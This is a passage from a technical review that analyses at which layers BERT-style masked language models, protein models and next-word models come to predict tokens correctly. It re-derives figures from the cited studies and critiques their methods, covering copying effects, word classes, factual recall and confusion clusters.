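For all tokens, the six blocks raise accuracy by a total of 0.273, and the first two blocks contribute 0.133 of that, or 49%. For the top 50 tokens, the first two blocks contribute 0.462 of the total gain of 0.608, or 76%.

Tzach and colleagues do not calculate an expected layer, the average block number weighted by gain, but it follows from their averages:

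$$\bar{E}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1(0.048) + 2(0.085) + 3(0.032) + 4(0.025) + 5(0.057) + 6(0.026)}{0.273} \approx 3.1$$

$$\bar{E}_{\text{top 50}} = \frac{1(0.243) + 2(0.219) + 3(0.043) + 4(0.054) + 5(0.033) + 6(0.016)}{0.608} \approx 2.1$$

If every block added the same amount, the result would be 3.5. The average token therefore improves only slightly earlier than it would with equal gains, while the top 50 improve more than a block earlier. For BERT-base, Aoyama and Schneider report 5.22, where equal gains would give 6.5, so accuracy there also rises more in the early blocks. They used a direct readout and measured accuracy over occurrences, so the two results agree only in their general direction.

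An expected layer is an average, so it also may not show which blocks contribute most. Block 3 accounts for only 12% of the total gain, even though the expected layer is 3.1. The average falls near block 3 because the two largest gains are on either side of it, at blocks 2 and 5.

The top 50 tokens have almost no effect on the average for all tokens. The test text contained about 29,000 different tokens, so a gain of 0.608 on 50 of them raises the overall mean by only about 0.001. Tzach and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from tokens with low APT, but this result was almost guaranteed with only 50 tokens in the comparison group.

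It is also unclear from the description whether the 50 tokens are the same at every block. Tzach and colleagues use them to show how quickly well-predicted tokens approach their final accuracy, which suggests that the group is fixed. If the best 50 were instead chosen again at each block, the column would cover different tokens at different blocks, and its expected layer would not describe how any particular group develops.

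### The larger step at block 5

Across all tokens, block 5 raises accuracy by 0.057, more than twice as much as block 4 or block 6. The top 50 tokens show no such jump, so the extra improvement must come from other tokens. Whether the jump means that block 5 does something special depends on how precise the scores are.

Tzach and colleagues report a standard deviation of around 1% for all their results, from at least five samples. Block 5's gain exceeds block 4's by 0.032. If the 1% is relative to each score and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in this difference is about 0.006, so the difference is well outside the noise. If the 1% means one percentage point, the uncertainty is about 0.024, and the difference could easily be chance. The smaller differences in gain between blocks 3, 4 and 6 are within the noise either way.

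Besides random error, differences in training can distort the curve, because each point depends on a separately trained output layer. If the output layer at block 4 trained badly, block 4's gain would be too small and block 5's too large. For a classification task, Tzach and colleagues chose training settings separately for each depth, and the best learning rate for block 1 was 1,000 times the rate for block 6. This tuning makes the comparison between depths fairer, but the size of a gain can then depend on how good the search for settings was.

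Results on that classification task give some support for a real effect, since accuracy rose by three points at block 5 and by only one point each at blocks 4 and 6. However, these differences are small and come from a different task, and the curve for masked tokens comes from a single trained model. Training several copies of BERT-6 from different random starting weights would show whether the larger step consistently falls at block 5.

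### What the embedding score measures

At block 0, BERT-6 has an accuracy of 0.037, over 1,000 times that of a random guess. Almost none of this score can come from masked positions, so it does not show that the embedding layer can already predict a few masked words. The following calculations are not in the paper, but they use only its test procedure and the model's design.

A layer-0 readout gives the same answer to every gap at a given place in the sequence, so with 128 places it can name at most 128 different tokens. Suppose, unrealistically, that each of these tokens occurred only at the place where the output layer names it. It would then be right in all of its masked tests, which are 80% of its total, and the contribution to mean APT would be

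$$\frac{128 \times 0.8}{29{,}000} \approx 0.0035$$

The best prediction at most positions is probably "the". A readout that always predicted "the" would gain only about 0.00003 from masked positions. Replaced positions can't help much either, since the random token is unrelated to the original.

That leaves the unchanged tokens, which make up 10% of the tests. An output layer that copied every visible token would get all of these right and score 0.10. The actual score of 0.037 is consistent with copying about 37% of the unchanged tokens, with each vocabulary token weighted equally.

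Copying falls short of 100% partly because it is a bad strategy for rare tokens. Suppose that a rare token $v$ is visible at a selected position. Either it is the original or it has replaced some other token. If replacements come evenly from the vocabulary, the odds of these two cases are $f_v$ to $1/30{,}522$, where $f_v$ is the token's share of ordinary text. Copying $v$ is right in the first case, while answering "the" is right in some of the second. Copying is therefore the better choice only if

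$$f_v > \frac{f_{\text{the}}}{30{,}522}$$

If "the" makes up 5% of the text, the threshold is about 1.6 occurrences per million tokens, or 19 in the training sample. Slightly more common tokens may also be hard to copy because the output layer is trained on few examples of them. A token that occurs 100 times in the training text would appear unchanged at a selected position only about 75 times over all 50 passes combined.

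Rosner and colleagues, from the same research group, had a validation set of the same size in which 9,386 of 28,273 tokens occurred more than 100 times. Perfect copying of only those tokens would give a mean APT of 0.033. The cut-off at 100 is arbitrary, so the close match with 0.037 may be partly luck, but copying can easily explain a score of this size.

Copying also explains the average APT of the top 50 tokens. If an output layer copied 49 of them perfectly and predicted the other one, "the", at every gap, the 49 would each have an APT of 0.10 and "the" would have 0.90. The average would be 0.116, close to the reported 0.123.

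Tzach and colleagues cite the rise in accuracy from block 0 to block 6 as part of their evidence that the blocks add much higher-level language structure to what the embedding layer contains. The low starting point is weak evidence for this, because a test at masked positions can't measure what the embedding table captures about word meanings.

In another experiment, they took the embedding layer of the 12-block BERT, which they expected to be better, froze it inside BERT-6 and trained the six blocks on top. Mean APT was significantly lower than when they trained all of BERT-6 together. This suggests that the embeddings and the blocks adapt to each other during training, so a block's gain partly depends on the particular embeddings below it.

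### How far copying lifts the later scores

If unchanged tokens account for the score at block 0, they must also contribute to the scores at later blocks. Let $S_\ell$ be the reported mean APT after block $\ell$, and let $a_\ell$, $r_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ be the accuracies at masked, replaced and unchanged positions. Then

$$S_\ell = 0.8\,a_\ell + 0.1\,r_\ell + 0.1\,u_\ell$$

Tzach and colleagues report only $S_\ell$. The masked-only curves from Yom Din and colleagues cannot fill this gap, since they measure agreement with the model's final answer. A rough range is still possible. Assume that replaced tokens are as hard to predict as masked ones, so that $r_\ell = a_\ell$. The accuracy at masked positions is then $(S_\ell - 0.1\,u_\ell)/0.9$, and the table gives the result for two levels of copying:

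| Block | Reported mean APT | Masked positions, if copying stays at 37% | Masked positions, if copying is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.053 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.148 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.204 |
| 6 | 0.310 | 0.303 | 0.233 |

Accuracy at masked positions in block 6 is therefore probably between 0.23 and 0.30. Even at the lower figure, most of the final score comes from prediction rather than copying. How much the early blocks predict is much less certain. Perfect copying alone would score 0.10, which is more than block 1's 0.085, so the average doesn't show that block 1 predicts any masked tokens.

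This uncertainty affects the shape of the curve. If the level of copying is the same at every block, the expected layer stays at 3.1. But if all of block 1's score comes from copying, and copying is perfect from block 2 onwards, the first two blocks supply only 33% of the improvement at masked positions, and the expected layer is 3.7, slightly later than for an even rise. So the finding that the first two blocks provide about half of the gain may not hold for masked tokens.

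The result for the top 50 tokens is much more reliable, because copying alone can't produce their score of 0.366 at block 1. Even if copying is perfect, the same calculation gives an accuracy at masked positions of about 0.30 after block 1, 0.54 after block 2 and 0.70 after block 6. One or two rounds of attention evidently bring in enough context to predict many of these tokens correctly.

Rosner and colleagues provide a partial check on the final score. They masked every ordinary token in 90,000 validation samples, one at a time, so their test involved no copying. Their average over all tokens was about 0.30, which is close to Tzach and colleagues' 0.31 and supports the higher end of the range.

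But their test was easier in one respect, because hiding a single token leaves more context than selecting 15% of them. They also took the reading before the feed-forward part of the last block. Settling the question would require recording results separately for masked, replaced and unchanged positions at every depth, which is only a small change to the original test.

### Test text and the fully trained model

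Tzach and colleagues don't make clear whether the training and test paragraphs were different. They describe both sets as random selections from their version of Wikipedia, which has about six million paragraphs. Two independent samples of 90,000 would share only about 1,350 paragraphs, or 1.5% of the test set, which would hardly affect the results. But if they used the same sample for both, the model had already been trained on every test paragraph 50 times and could have memorised some of the answers. Rosner and colleagues got a similar result with a validation set, which makes a large effect from memorisation less likely.

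The fully trained model, DistilBERT, was trained on all of Wikipedia, so its training data almost certainly included any test paragraph taken from there. It was also trained partly to imitate a larger model, so the amount of training text is not its only difference from the small BERT-6.

Tzach and colleagues plot DistilBERT's accuracy but give no curve by depth. Its mean APT can be estimated from their analysis of which tokens the model confuses. About 23,200 of the 29,000 tokens met a minimum standard, and their APT averaged about 0.59. Counting the rest as zero gives an overall mean of about 0.48. The same calculation for the small BERT-6 gives 0.31, which matches the reported figure, so the DistilBERT estimate seems reasonable.

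The fully trained model is thus about 1.5 times as accurate as the model used for the depth curve. The expected layer depends on whether the extra accuracy comes mainly from the last blocks or is spread over all of them. Tzach and colleagues call their simulations small-scale and say that the results need testing on a wider range of text.

### Newer text models

No one appears to have published a curve like this for ModernBERT or its relatives, with a new output layer at every depth and equal weight for every token. The closest equivalents for newer text models come from diffusion language models.

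*Steering Without Breaking* found that predictions formed gradually in its models with 124 million parameters and abruptly in those with seven and eight billion. The fairly steady rise in BERT-6 fits that pattern. However, the paper used direct readouts, and a trained readout might show a gradual rise in the large models too.

Zhong and colleagues found that LLaDA's accuracy rose at both masked and visible positions, so the rise is not just better copying of visible tokens. The model's hidden states changed smoothly, with the main exception between the embedding layer and block 1. This makes sense if the first block has to bring context to positions that started without any.

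Zhong and colleagues also compared the direction of each block's update with the direction from the current state to the final one. The two tended to agree, so the middle blocks were moving the state towards its final form even while direct readouts from the early layers were poor. This is another reason not to assume that a block is doing little because it adds little accuracy. Their accuracy scores use the model's own generated text as the correct answer, so they cannot be compared directly with the 0.31 for BERT-6.

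### Protein models

Masked protein models are more like BERT. They learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the sequence. There are about 20 common amino acids, so a random guess is right about 5% of the time.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, studied 26 models from seven families, including ESM-2, a widely used series of masked models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. They fitted the tuned lens on about 435,000 protein sequences, using only the masked positions for masked models. They then masked 15% of the amino acids in 40 other sequences, used the lens to read a prediction from every layer, and measured how often each layer's top prediction matched the last layer's.

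In most families, this agreement was often fairly high in the early layers and stayed roughly level through much of the network. In the larger ESM-2 models, the clearest gains came in the final layers. The full probability distribution approached its final form more steadily, mostly in the later layers. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top prediction is often fixed well before the final layer and that later layers mainly adjust the model's confidence.

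The high early agreement in the protein models should be compared with a baseline, because always giving the same answer can score well when there are so few amino acids to choose from. If the last layer chose the same amino acid at 15% of masked positions, a readout that always gave that amino acid would have 15% agreement without using any context. In BERT-6, a fixed answer would add almost nothing to mean APT. The protein curves may therefore look better than the BERT-6 curve in the early layers simply because of how researchers score the predictions.

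Siji and colleagues also tested the layers on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of experiments on the effects of mutations. For each layer, they used the model's own head to compare the probabilities of the original and mutated amino acids, and measured how well the resulting ranking of mutations matched the experimental one. They therefore scored the direct readout at masked positions against laboratory results instead of the hidden amino acid.

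The performance of ESM-2 models with fewer than 650 million parameters improved fairly steadily with depth, while models with 650 million or more did well by the middle layers and then gained little. At every size, though, the first half of the layers brought only a small improvement. In BERT-6, the first two of six blocks supply about half of the reported gain. The difference in readouts may explain much of this contrast.

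Other protein models had different curves. In Profluent-E1, most of the improvement came in the first 60% of the layers. In ESM3, which learns from both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of proteins, performance was nearly flat for the first 60% and rose mainly after that. Siji and colleagues found that ESM3's hidden states in those early layers were very similar whether they gave it only a protein's sequence or only its structure. They suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form before the main work of prediction begins. If so, layers can do work that prediction needs without raising accuracy themselves.

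*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows in more detail how a late prediction can depend on early layers. It studies ESM2-8M, a smaller ESM-2 model that has six layers, like BERT-6. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model has learned this so strongly that it predicts methionine at a masked first position even for most proteins that begin with something else. It also ranked methionine first for 57 of 63 varied test sequences, including shuffled and random ones.

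Predicting methionine at a masked first position needs no information about the particular protein, but it does depend on the position being first. In ESM2-8M, position enters only through attention, so at layer 0 a masked first position looks like any other masked position. Jedryszek and Crook switched off the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in turn, only at the masked position. Switching off attention in layer 6 stopped the methionine prediction in 91% of sequences, and switching off any other single part did not cause widespread failure.

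Layer 6 relies on earlier layers to produce the prediction. When Jedryszek and Crook kept only one attention head, in layer 6, the model predicted methionine in 5% of cases. With only one head from layer 1, it did so in 50%, and with both heads, in 100%. Adding the two heads' outputs without letting the first head influence the second gave 15%. The accuracy gain at each layer can't show how much that layer contributed to a result like this, because the layer-6 head depends on the layer-1 head's output.

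The example also shows how a trained readout could make a prediction seem to form earlier than it does. Heads in layers 1, 4 and 5 mark the masked position as the first in the sequence, and the head in layer 6 uses this mark to write the methionine signal. A readout trained on layer 5 could learn that a position with this mark is usually methionine, and so give the right answer one layer before the model does.

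## Which tokens are predicted early and which late

The accuracy curve for BERT-6 is an average over about 29,000 tokens, and the model predicts some of them far better than others. Part of the difference is due to frequency. Tzach and colleagues ranked the tokens from most to least common, split the ranking into 200 consecutive groups, and averaged the fully trained model's APT within each group. The averages rise with frequency, but the APT of individual tokens varies widely around them.

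APT varies widely between tokens. The ratios of wrong to right guesses that Tzach and colleagues report for a few tokens imply that the model got "diego" right in 88 of 112 tests, an APT of 0.79, but "biologist" in only 8 of 27. "North" and "may" are much more common words than "diego", yet their APTs can be at most 0.73 and 0.59. "Diego" often follows "san", which makes it easy to predict, while "can" or one of the eleven other months could fit where "may" is masked.

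Common tokens might be predicted more accurately on average because the model is trained on more examples of them and its prediction head favours them. Copying may also help, since it can add up to 0.10 to the APT of a token that is common enough to be worth copying. But all these results come from complete models, so they show which tokens a model predicts well, not whether those predictions are already accurate before the last block.

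*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) used 5,000 sentences from the British National Corpus to measure how unusual each token's hidden state was compared with the typical states at the same layer. In the lower layers, rare tokens had much more unusual states than common ones, and the difference faded towards the top layers. However, these tokens were not masked. A masked position starts from the same vector whether the missing word is common or rare, so this result doesn't show that the model predicts common words earlier.

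### The 50 best tokens are not the 50 most common

The closest thing to a depth curve for common tokens in BERT-6 is the column for the 50 tokens with the highest APT, where most of the gain comes from the first two blocks. These tokens need not be common words like "the" and "of", because a token can have a high APT when its neighbours make it easy to predict, as with "diego".

If the 50 tokens were chosen again at each block, the column would be an upper limit on the score of any fixed group of 50, because the best 50 at a given block score at least as high as any other 50. Its high score at block 1 would be partly due to the selection, and wouldn't show that the tokens that do best at block 6 had also improved early.

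Choosing the tokens with the best scores also favors those that scored well by chance. Suppose a thousand rare tokens are each tested nine times independently, with a true accuracy of 50%. About 20 of them would get at least eight right by chance and could enter the top 50. A group of common tokens chosen in advance would avoid this bias, and each token would have thousands of tests.

The reported scores raise some doubt about how the group was chosen. The top 50 tokens average 0.731 after the last block, so at most 49 of some 29,000 tokens can have scored higher. That seems too few, given how widely APT varies and how many rare tokens could score well by luck. Perhaps Tzach and colleagues considered only tokens that were tested many times, or chose the group by frequency after all. A curve for each frequency group at every block would answer the question directly.

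### Word classes in BERT-base

Aoyama and Schneider tracked tokens by part of speech instead. Their direct readout of the web reviews gave 722,670 predictions across 13 depths. They put each predicted word into its sentence and used an automatic tagger to find its part of speech. A prediction could match the original word, match only its part of speech, or match neither.

BERT-base predicted the right part of speech at earlier layers than the exact word. The expected layer was 3.68 for part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. Part-of-speech accuracy rose mainly in the lower layers and levelled off around the middle. The share of predictions with the right part of speech but the wrong word peaked at layers 5 and 6, then fell as later layers corrected more of these words.

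The expected layer varies a lot between classes:

| Word class | Tokens | Right part of speech | Right word | Right word, within multiword expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles ("to" in "to buy", "not") | 1,314 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 1.40 |
| Determiners | 3,525 | 2.16 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Prepositions | 3,368 | 3.16 | 5.01 | 5.18 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 2,950 | 3.10 | 5.14 | 5.08 |
| Adverbs | 3,080 | 3.42 | 5.74 | 5.30 |
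| Coordinating conjunctions | 1,803 | 5.48 | 5.88 | 4.74 |
| Adjectives | 3,169 | 4.04 | 6.45 | 6.35 |
| Verbs | 5,328 | 3.96 | 6.73 | 6.38 |
| Numerals | 555 | 5.70 | 6.73 | 7.23 |
| Pronouns | 5,264 | 3.91 | 6.76 | 5.96 |
| Nouns | 7,265 | 3.98 | 7.53 | 6.99 |
| Proper nouns | 1,406 | 6.68 | 8.05 | 7.88 |

Aoyama and Schneider compare these values with 6, which they describe as the middle layer and the result of equal gains at every layer. Equal gains over layers 1 to 12 would actually give 6.5. The difference matters most for adjectives, whose value of 6.45 seems slightly late compared with 6 but is almost exactly what equal gains would give.

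Word classes with a small, fixed set of words are generally predicted early, and classes that keep gaining new words are predicted late. For nouns, the expected layer for the right word is 3.6 layers after the one for the right part of speech, since knowing that a gap needs a noun still leaves thousands of options. The difference is 0.3 layers for particles and 0.4 for coordinating conjunctions, because there are so few words to choose from. Proper nouns are late on both measures, so even predicting that a gap needs a name takes most of the model's layers.

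The overall value of 5.22 is lower than the values for most classes. Weighting each class in the paper's full table by its number of tokens would give an average of about 6.0. The overall value is lower because it gives more weight to classes with larger gains in accuracy and seems to include tokens that the table leaves out, such as punctuation. It therefore describes the predictions that BERT eventually gets right more than it describes the typical word.

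An expected layer also doesn't show how accurate a class becomes, and a late loss can distort it. If a class gained 60 points at layer 3 and lost 5 at layer 12, the result would be

$$\frac{3(60) - 12(5)}{60 - 5} \approx 2.2$$

although nothing had improved before layer 3. The value of 2.08 for particles could partly reflect such a loss.

Some of the early correct predictions may also be defaults that don't depend on context. The direct readout uses BERT's own head, which Kobayashi and colleagues showed pushes predictions towards common words. If layer 3 predicted "to" at a large share of gaps, it would often be right when the missing word was "to", and particles would seem to be predicted early even if the layer used no information from the context. Counting how often layer 3 wrongly predicts "to" would show how much this matters.

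### Pronouns and multiword expressions

Pronouns are the main exception to the pattern. English has only a few dozen of them and uses them constantly, yet their expected layer of 6.76 is about the same as for verbs. (Numerals are also late, but digits can combine into endless numbers.)

Subject pronouns such as "he" and "we" have an expected layer of 6.34, while object forms such as "him" and "us" have 8.19. This contradicts the explanation Aoyama and Schneider first considered, subject-verb agreement, which earlier studies had found BERT handles best around layers 8 and 9. If agreement were the reason, the subject pronouns should be the late ones.

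They then suggested that object pronouns more often depend on a distant word, but one of their examples counts against this. In the review that reads "made [MASK] feel secure in our decision to buy when we did", the missing word is "us", and both "our" and "we" are close by. Even so, "us" ranked only eighth at layer 3 and fifth at layer 6, behind "him", "me", "her" and "them". It reached first place at layer 11.

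A simpler explanation is that almost any object pronoun fits "made [MASK] feel". The form of a verb often narrows down its subject, but not its object. In standard English, for example, "am" requires "I", and "was" rules out "we" and "they". Pronouns are a small class, but some gaps still allow most of them. Aoyama and Schneider didn't test this explanation.

They tested whether fewer options lead to earlier predictions by using multiword expressions, such as idioms and noun compounds, in which a word should have fewer plausible alternatives. In 10 of 14 word classes, including nouns and verbs, the expected layer for the right word was lower inside these expressions. This supports the idea, but most differences are under 0.7 of a layer, and the paper gives no margins of error. The words inside the expressions may also differ from those outside in other ways, such as being more common.

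In nine of 14 classes, however, the right part of speech tended to come later inside multiword expressions. The review with "garage" missing from "fixed my [MASK] doors" suggests why. At layer 3, the leading guesses were mainly adjectives that suit the word "my", including "own", "new", "personal" and "old". By layer 6, more nouns that go with "doors" had appeared, such as "bedroom", "hotel" and "kitchen", but "own" was still first. At layer 12, the list was mostly nouns, but "garage" was only second.

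Either an adjective or a noun can come before "doors", so grammar alone can't determine the masked word's part of speech. The model also has to use information about what kinds of doors a firm might fix. For all nouns in multiword expressions, the most common wrong prediction from layer 2 to layer 12 was an adjective. Aoyama and Schneider describe their explanations for these patterns as highly speculative.

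### Facts in BERT-base

To predict the missing word in "The capital of Germany is [MASK]", the model needs to have learned a fact, because grammar and common phrases are not enough. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, the standard collection of such sentences, in which every answer is a single token. Wallat and colleagues used it to test their trained heads for BERT-base and counted how often each layer's top guess was correct. They also calculated what they call total knowledge, which in effect counts a fact as known if at least one layer's head gives the right answer.

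| Test | Sentences | Correct at the last layer | Correct at any layer | Share of known facts missed by the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (41 types of relation) | 34,017 | 29% | 34% | 15% |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,528 | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| ConceptNet (general concepts) | 12,514 | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| SQuAD (rewritten questions) | 305 | 13% | 20% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded scores. Wallat and colleagues themselves report 18% for T-REx and about 33% for the other tests. Their main summary says that intermediate layers contribute 17% to 60% of total knowledge, but the high end seems to come from versions of BERT that they trained further on other tasks. In one version trained to answer questions, 15% of T-REx was correctly predicted by at least one layer but only 6% by the last layer, so the last layer missed 60% of those facts.

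In the original BERT, accuracy on most relation types followed the overall curve, rising steeply after layer 8. The answers for "official language of" became readable only in the last two layers. Of the 41 relation types in T-REx, six nearly doubled their accuracy at the last layer, while three others did best at an earlier layer. Accuracy on "member of", for example, declined in the last layers.

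BERT never seemed to learn the relation "diplomatic relation". This may be a problem with the test. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) explains that some relations in T-REx have a single answer, such as "capital of", while others, such as "shares border with", have several. Most countries have diplomatic relations with most others, but each test sentence accepts only one country as the answer. A model that always predicted a correct country could still score close to zero.

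In a longer version of the study, Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model predicts facts late because it must first work out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In BERT-large, this ability is centred around layer 16 of 24, which is consistent with their explanation. However, most of these short test sentences mention their subject only once, so the model has few such references to resolve. Some other step, such as retrieving the fact itself, may be responsible.

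### How a fact can be readable at one layer and lost later

For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", the head at layer 10 correctly predicted "Philadelphia", but at the last layer "Philadelphia" ranked 26th.

Each block adds an update to the hidden state, which can raise the scores of other candidates more than that of the right answer. BERT's weights don't change while it processes a sentence, so this isn't forgetting in the usual sense. For example, layer 10 might reflect a general association between Rocky Balboa and Philadelphia, and later blocks might raise the scores of places that suit the surname. Earlier research cited by Wallat and colleagues found that BERT tends to predict people's nationality from the sound of their names. The information about Philadelphia may still be in the last hidden state, but too weak to make it the top prediction.

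Wallat and colleagues argue that the last layers drop facts to make room for knowledge about the model's task. This makes sense for the versions trained on other tasks, because all the versions had similar scores up to layer 6 and diverged only after that. It explains less about the original BERT, whose last layer was trained to fill in missing words.

Some of the apparent loss may also come from the method, because counting a fact as known if any layer predicts it correctly gives the model many attempts. Suppose that in 10% of the sentences, the prediction heads of BERT's last four layers each pick independently and at random between two cities, one of which is correct. The last layer would be right in half of these sentences, or 5% of all sentences. At least one of the four layers would be right in 94% of them, or 9.4% of all sentences. The last layer would then appear to have lost 4.4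 percentage points of knowledge, close to the five points that Wallat and colleagues found on T-REx, even though all four layers were equally accurate.

Real layers are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller than in this example. Researchers could measure it by training several heads on the last layer from different starting weights and counting how many facts at least one head gets right. They could also check whether layer 10 predicts "Philadelphia" for many other people. If it does, its prediction for Rocky Balboa could be a default that happens to be correct. The relation types that reliably do better at an earlier layer are stronger evidence of a real loss, but there are only three.

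The same gap appears in ordinary text. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the tuned lens to a 12-layer next-word model at 204,800 positions. The correct token was the top guess at some depth for 47% of positions, but in the final output for only 39%. The model therefore lost about a sixth of the tokens it had right at some point, similar to BERT's share on T-REx. Since this test used all kinds of tokens, the loss doesn't seem to be specific to facts.

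### Word classes and facts in next-word models

Newer models that predict the next word reach their final predictions for different word classes in a similar order. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 text openings per word class and used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at around layer 5 for determiners and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. It also happened early for prepositions and punctuation.

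This measure favours common words because the early layers predict very common tokens at most positions. When the final prediction is "the", an early layer has often predicted it by default. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time the final token reached the top and found similar results, but a default prediction that happened to be right would look settled from the start by this measure too. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of the first layer's predictions of very common tokens differed from the final prediction, so an early "the" is usually not evidence that the model has identified where "the" belongs.

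*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, applied the direct readout to the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B. Rathi defined a token as settled once the rank of the correct word stayed the same for five layers. On average this happened at layer 21.9 for conjunctions, about 25 for determiners and prepositions, about 27 for nouns and verbs, and 27.9 for proper nouns. The order is similar to Gupta and colleagues', but every category settles much later, largely because of how Rathi defined settling. Rathi assigned tokens that never settled to the last layer and left out those that settled before layer 10, so the average of 27.9 means that hardly any proper nouns settled before the last layer.

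Next-word models also predict facts fairly late. Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers first became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. In longer answers, the first token was the hardest to predict. In Pythia-6.9B, the three tokens of an answer such as "New York City" appeared at around layers 27, 20 and 12, because later tokens are easier to predict once the model has the earlier ones. The BERT tests can't show this effect because all their answers are single tokens.

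*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) found a more sudden change. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions and averaged the hidden states of questions that received the same answer, such as "Argentina". At each layer, Rana then checked whether a new question's hidden state was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was true for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other models had similar one-layer jumps, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. BERT-base's steep rise after layer 8 begins within this range, at 67%.

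These states also affect the model's answers. Rana took questions the model had answered wrongly and shifted their states from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Shifts late in the network corrected 83% to 97% of the answers, while shifts before the jump corrected at most 1%. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the prediction position only at the jump, and may then overwrite anything added before it. This would also explain why a fact can stay unreadable through so many of BERT's layers, but neither Rana nor Wallat and colleagues tested it.

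In three of Rana's four models, more than half of the wrong answers were near misses, meaning the model picked the right option when the question was asked as multiple choice. The right answer was often already among the closest averages at the jump. This supports the view that a model can have a fact available and still rank another answer higher. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) traces a related problem in counting the characters in a word, using direct readouts to find where a model suppresses the correct answer.

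### Candidates, distance and frequency

Three factors recur in this research as explanations for why the model predicts some tokens in earlier layers than others: how many words could plausibly fill the gap, how far away the relevant words are, and how often the model saw the answer in training. These factors are hard to separate because they usually occur together. For example, "the" is very common, has few competitors, and depends mostly on the words next to it, while a surname is rare, has thousands of competitors, and may depend on a name several sentences earlier.

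The number of candidates explains the most, if it means the number of words that could fill a particular gap rather than the size of the word class. It fits the delay between predicting a noun's part of speech and predicting the noun itself, the late prediction of object pronouns, and the results for words in fixed phrases and the later tokens of a long answer. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" was the top guess after "Abraham" from the first layer, although it is a much rarer word than "us". In a sentence about the speed of light, "second" became the top guess only at the last layer.

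The number of plausible answers doesn't fully explain how early a token is predicted. A question about a country's official language has few plausible answers, yet BERT's answers became readable only in the last two layers. The model has to retrieve a fact that the sentence doesn't contain, which may take many layers even when there are few options.

The evidence that distant clues delay a prediction is weaker. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found signs that BERT-base draws on context in its middle and deep layers to predict masked words. This could be because distant clues take longer to use, but it would also happen if the model needed several layers to process nearby ones. In the "us" example, the helpful pronouns were close to the gap. In "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", the name is only three words away, yet facts are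 among the last tokens to be predicted.

How often a fact appears in training affects whether BERT can predict it at all. Wallat and colleagues trained BERT further on the LAMA facts, written as short sentences. After one pass, the last layer's score had risen from 10% to 11% on Google-RE and from 29% to 44% on T-REx. After ten passes, the scores were 96% and 87%, but BERT had become much worse at predicting masked words in ordinary text. Wallat and colleagues didn't report whether more repetition also made facts readable at earlier layers.

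Token frequency doesn't easily explain why pronouns, which are common, are predicted late, or why "Lincoln", which is rarer, is predicted early. Frequency matters most clearly in default guesses, when an early layer correctly predicts a common word before the model has used much of the context. A better test would compare predictions of the same token in different contexts. "Diego" has the same overall frequency whether it follows "san" or appears in the name of the painter Diego Rivera, so if it could be predicted several layers earlier after "san", frequency could not explain the difference.

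## How wrong guesses change with depth

Per-token accuracy counts all wrong guesses equally, though some are more sensible than others. Guessing "large" instead of "small" leaves a sentence grammatical, while guessing "of" usually does not. Tzach and colleagues therefore recorded which tokens BERT-6 guessed in place of which, and grouped the tokens it regularly confused. They argue that these groups become sharper from block to block, and that the blocks add language structure that the embedding layer lacks. Their examples are striking, but their counts give little support for the claim that the groups become sharper.

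### From a table of guesses to clusters

They ran 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs through the model at least 30 times. Each time, they selected one random token per paragraph and masked, replaced or kept it in the usual 80/10/10 proportions. They recorded the results in a confusion matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ counts how often the model guessed token $j$ when the original was token $i$. Correct guesses lie on the diagonal.

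Tzach and colleagues drop every row in which some wrong token has a higher count than the right one. They divide each remaining row by its diagonal entry, so that 0.05 means one wrong guess of a particular kind for every 20 correct guesses. They then link two tokens only if the score is above 0.05 in both directions:

$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_{ij}/M_{ii} > 0.05 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A_{ij} = B_{ij}\,B_{ji}$$

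A cluster contains every token reachable from a starting token by following any number of these links. A token without links forms its own cluster.

Here is an invented example with four tokens:

| Original token | Guessed "february" | Guessed "may" | Guessed "can" | Guessed "ought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| february | 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| may | 10 | 80 | 9 | 0 |
| can | 0 | 15 | 200 | 1 |
| ought | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

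The token "ought" is excluded immediately because the model guessed "can" more often. The scores between "february" and "may" are 0.12 and 0.125, and those between "may" and "can" are 0.11 and 0.075, so both pairs are linked. The model never confused "february" with "can", but all three tokens end up in one cluster because "may" connects them.

If the model had guessed "may" for "can" only 8 times instead of 15, that score would have fallen to 0.04 and the link would have disappeared, leaving "can" on its own, even though the model would still guess "can" for "may" as often as before. A token can therefore form its own cluster even when the model often gets it wrong. In the fully trained model, single tokens had an average APT of 0.614, so the model got them wrong in 39% of tests on average. Those errors were either spread over many tokens or went in only one direction.

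### Months, directions and drifting meanings

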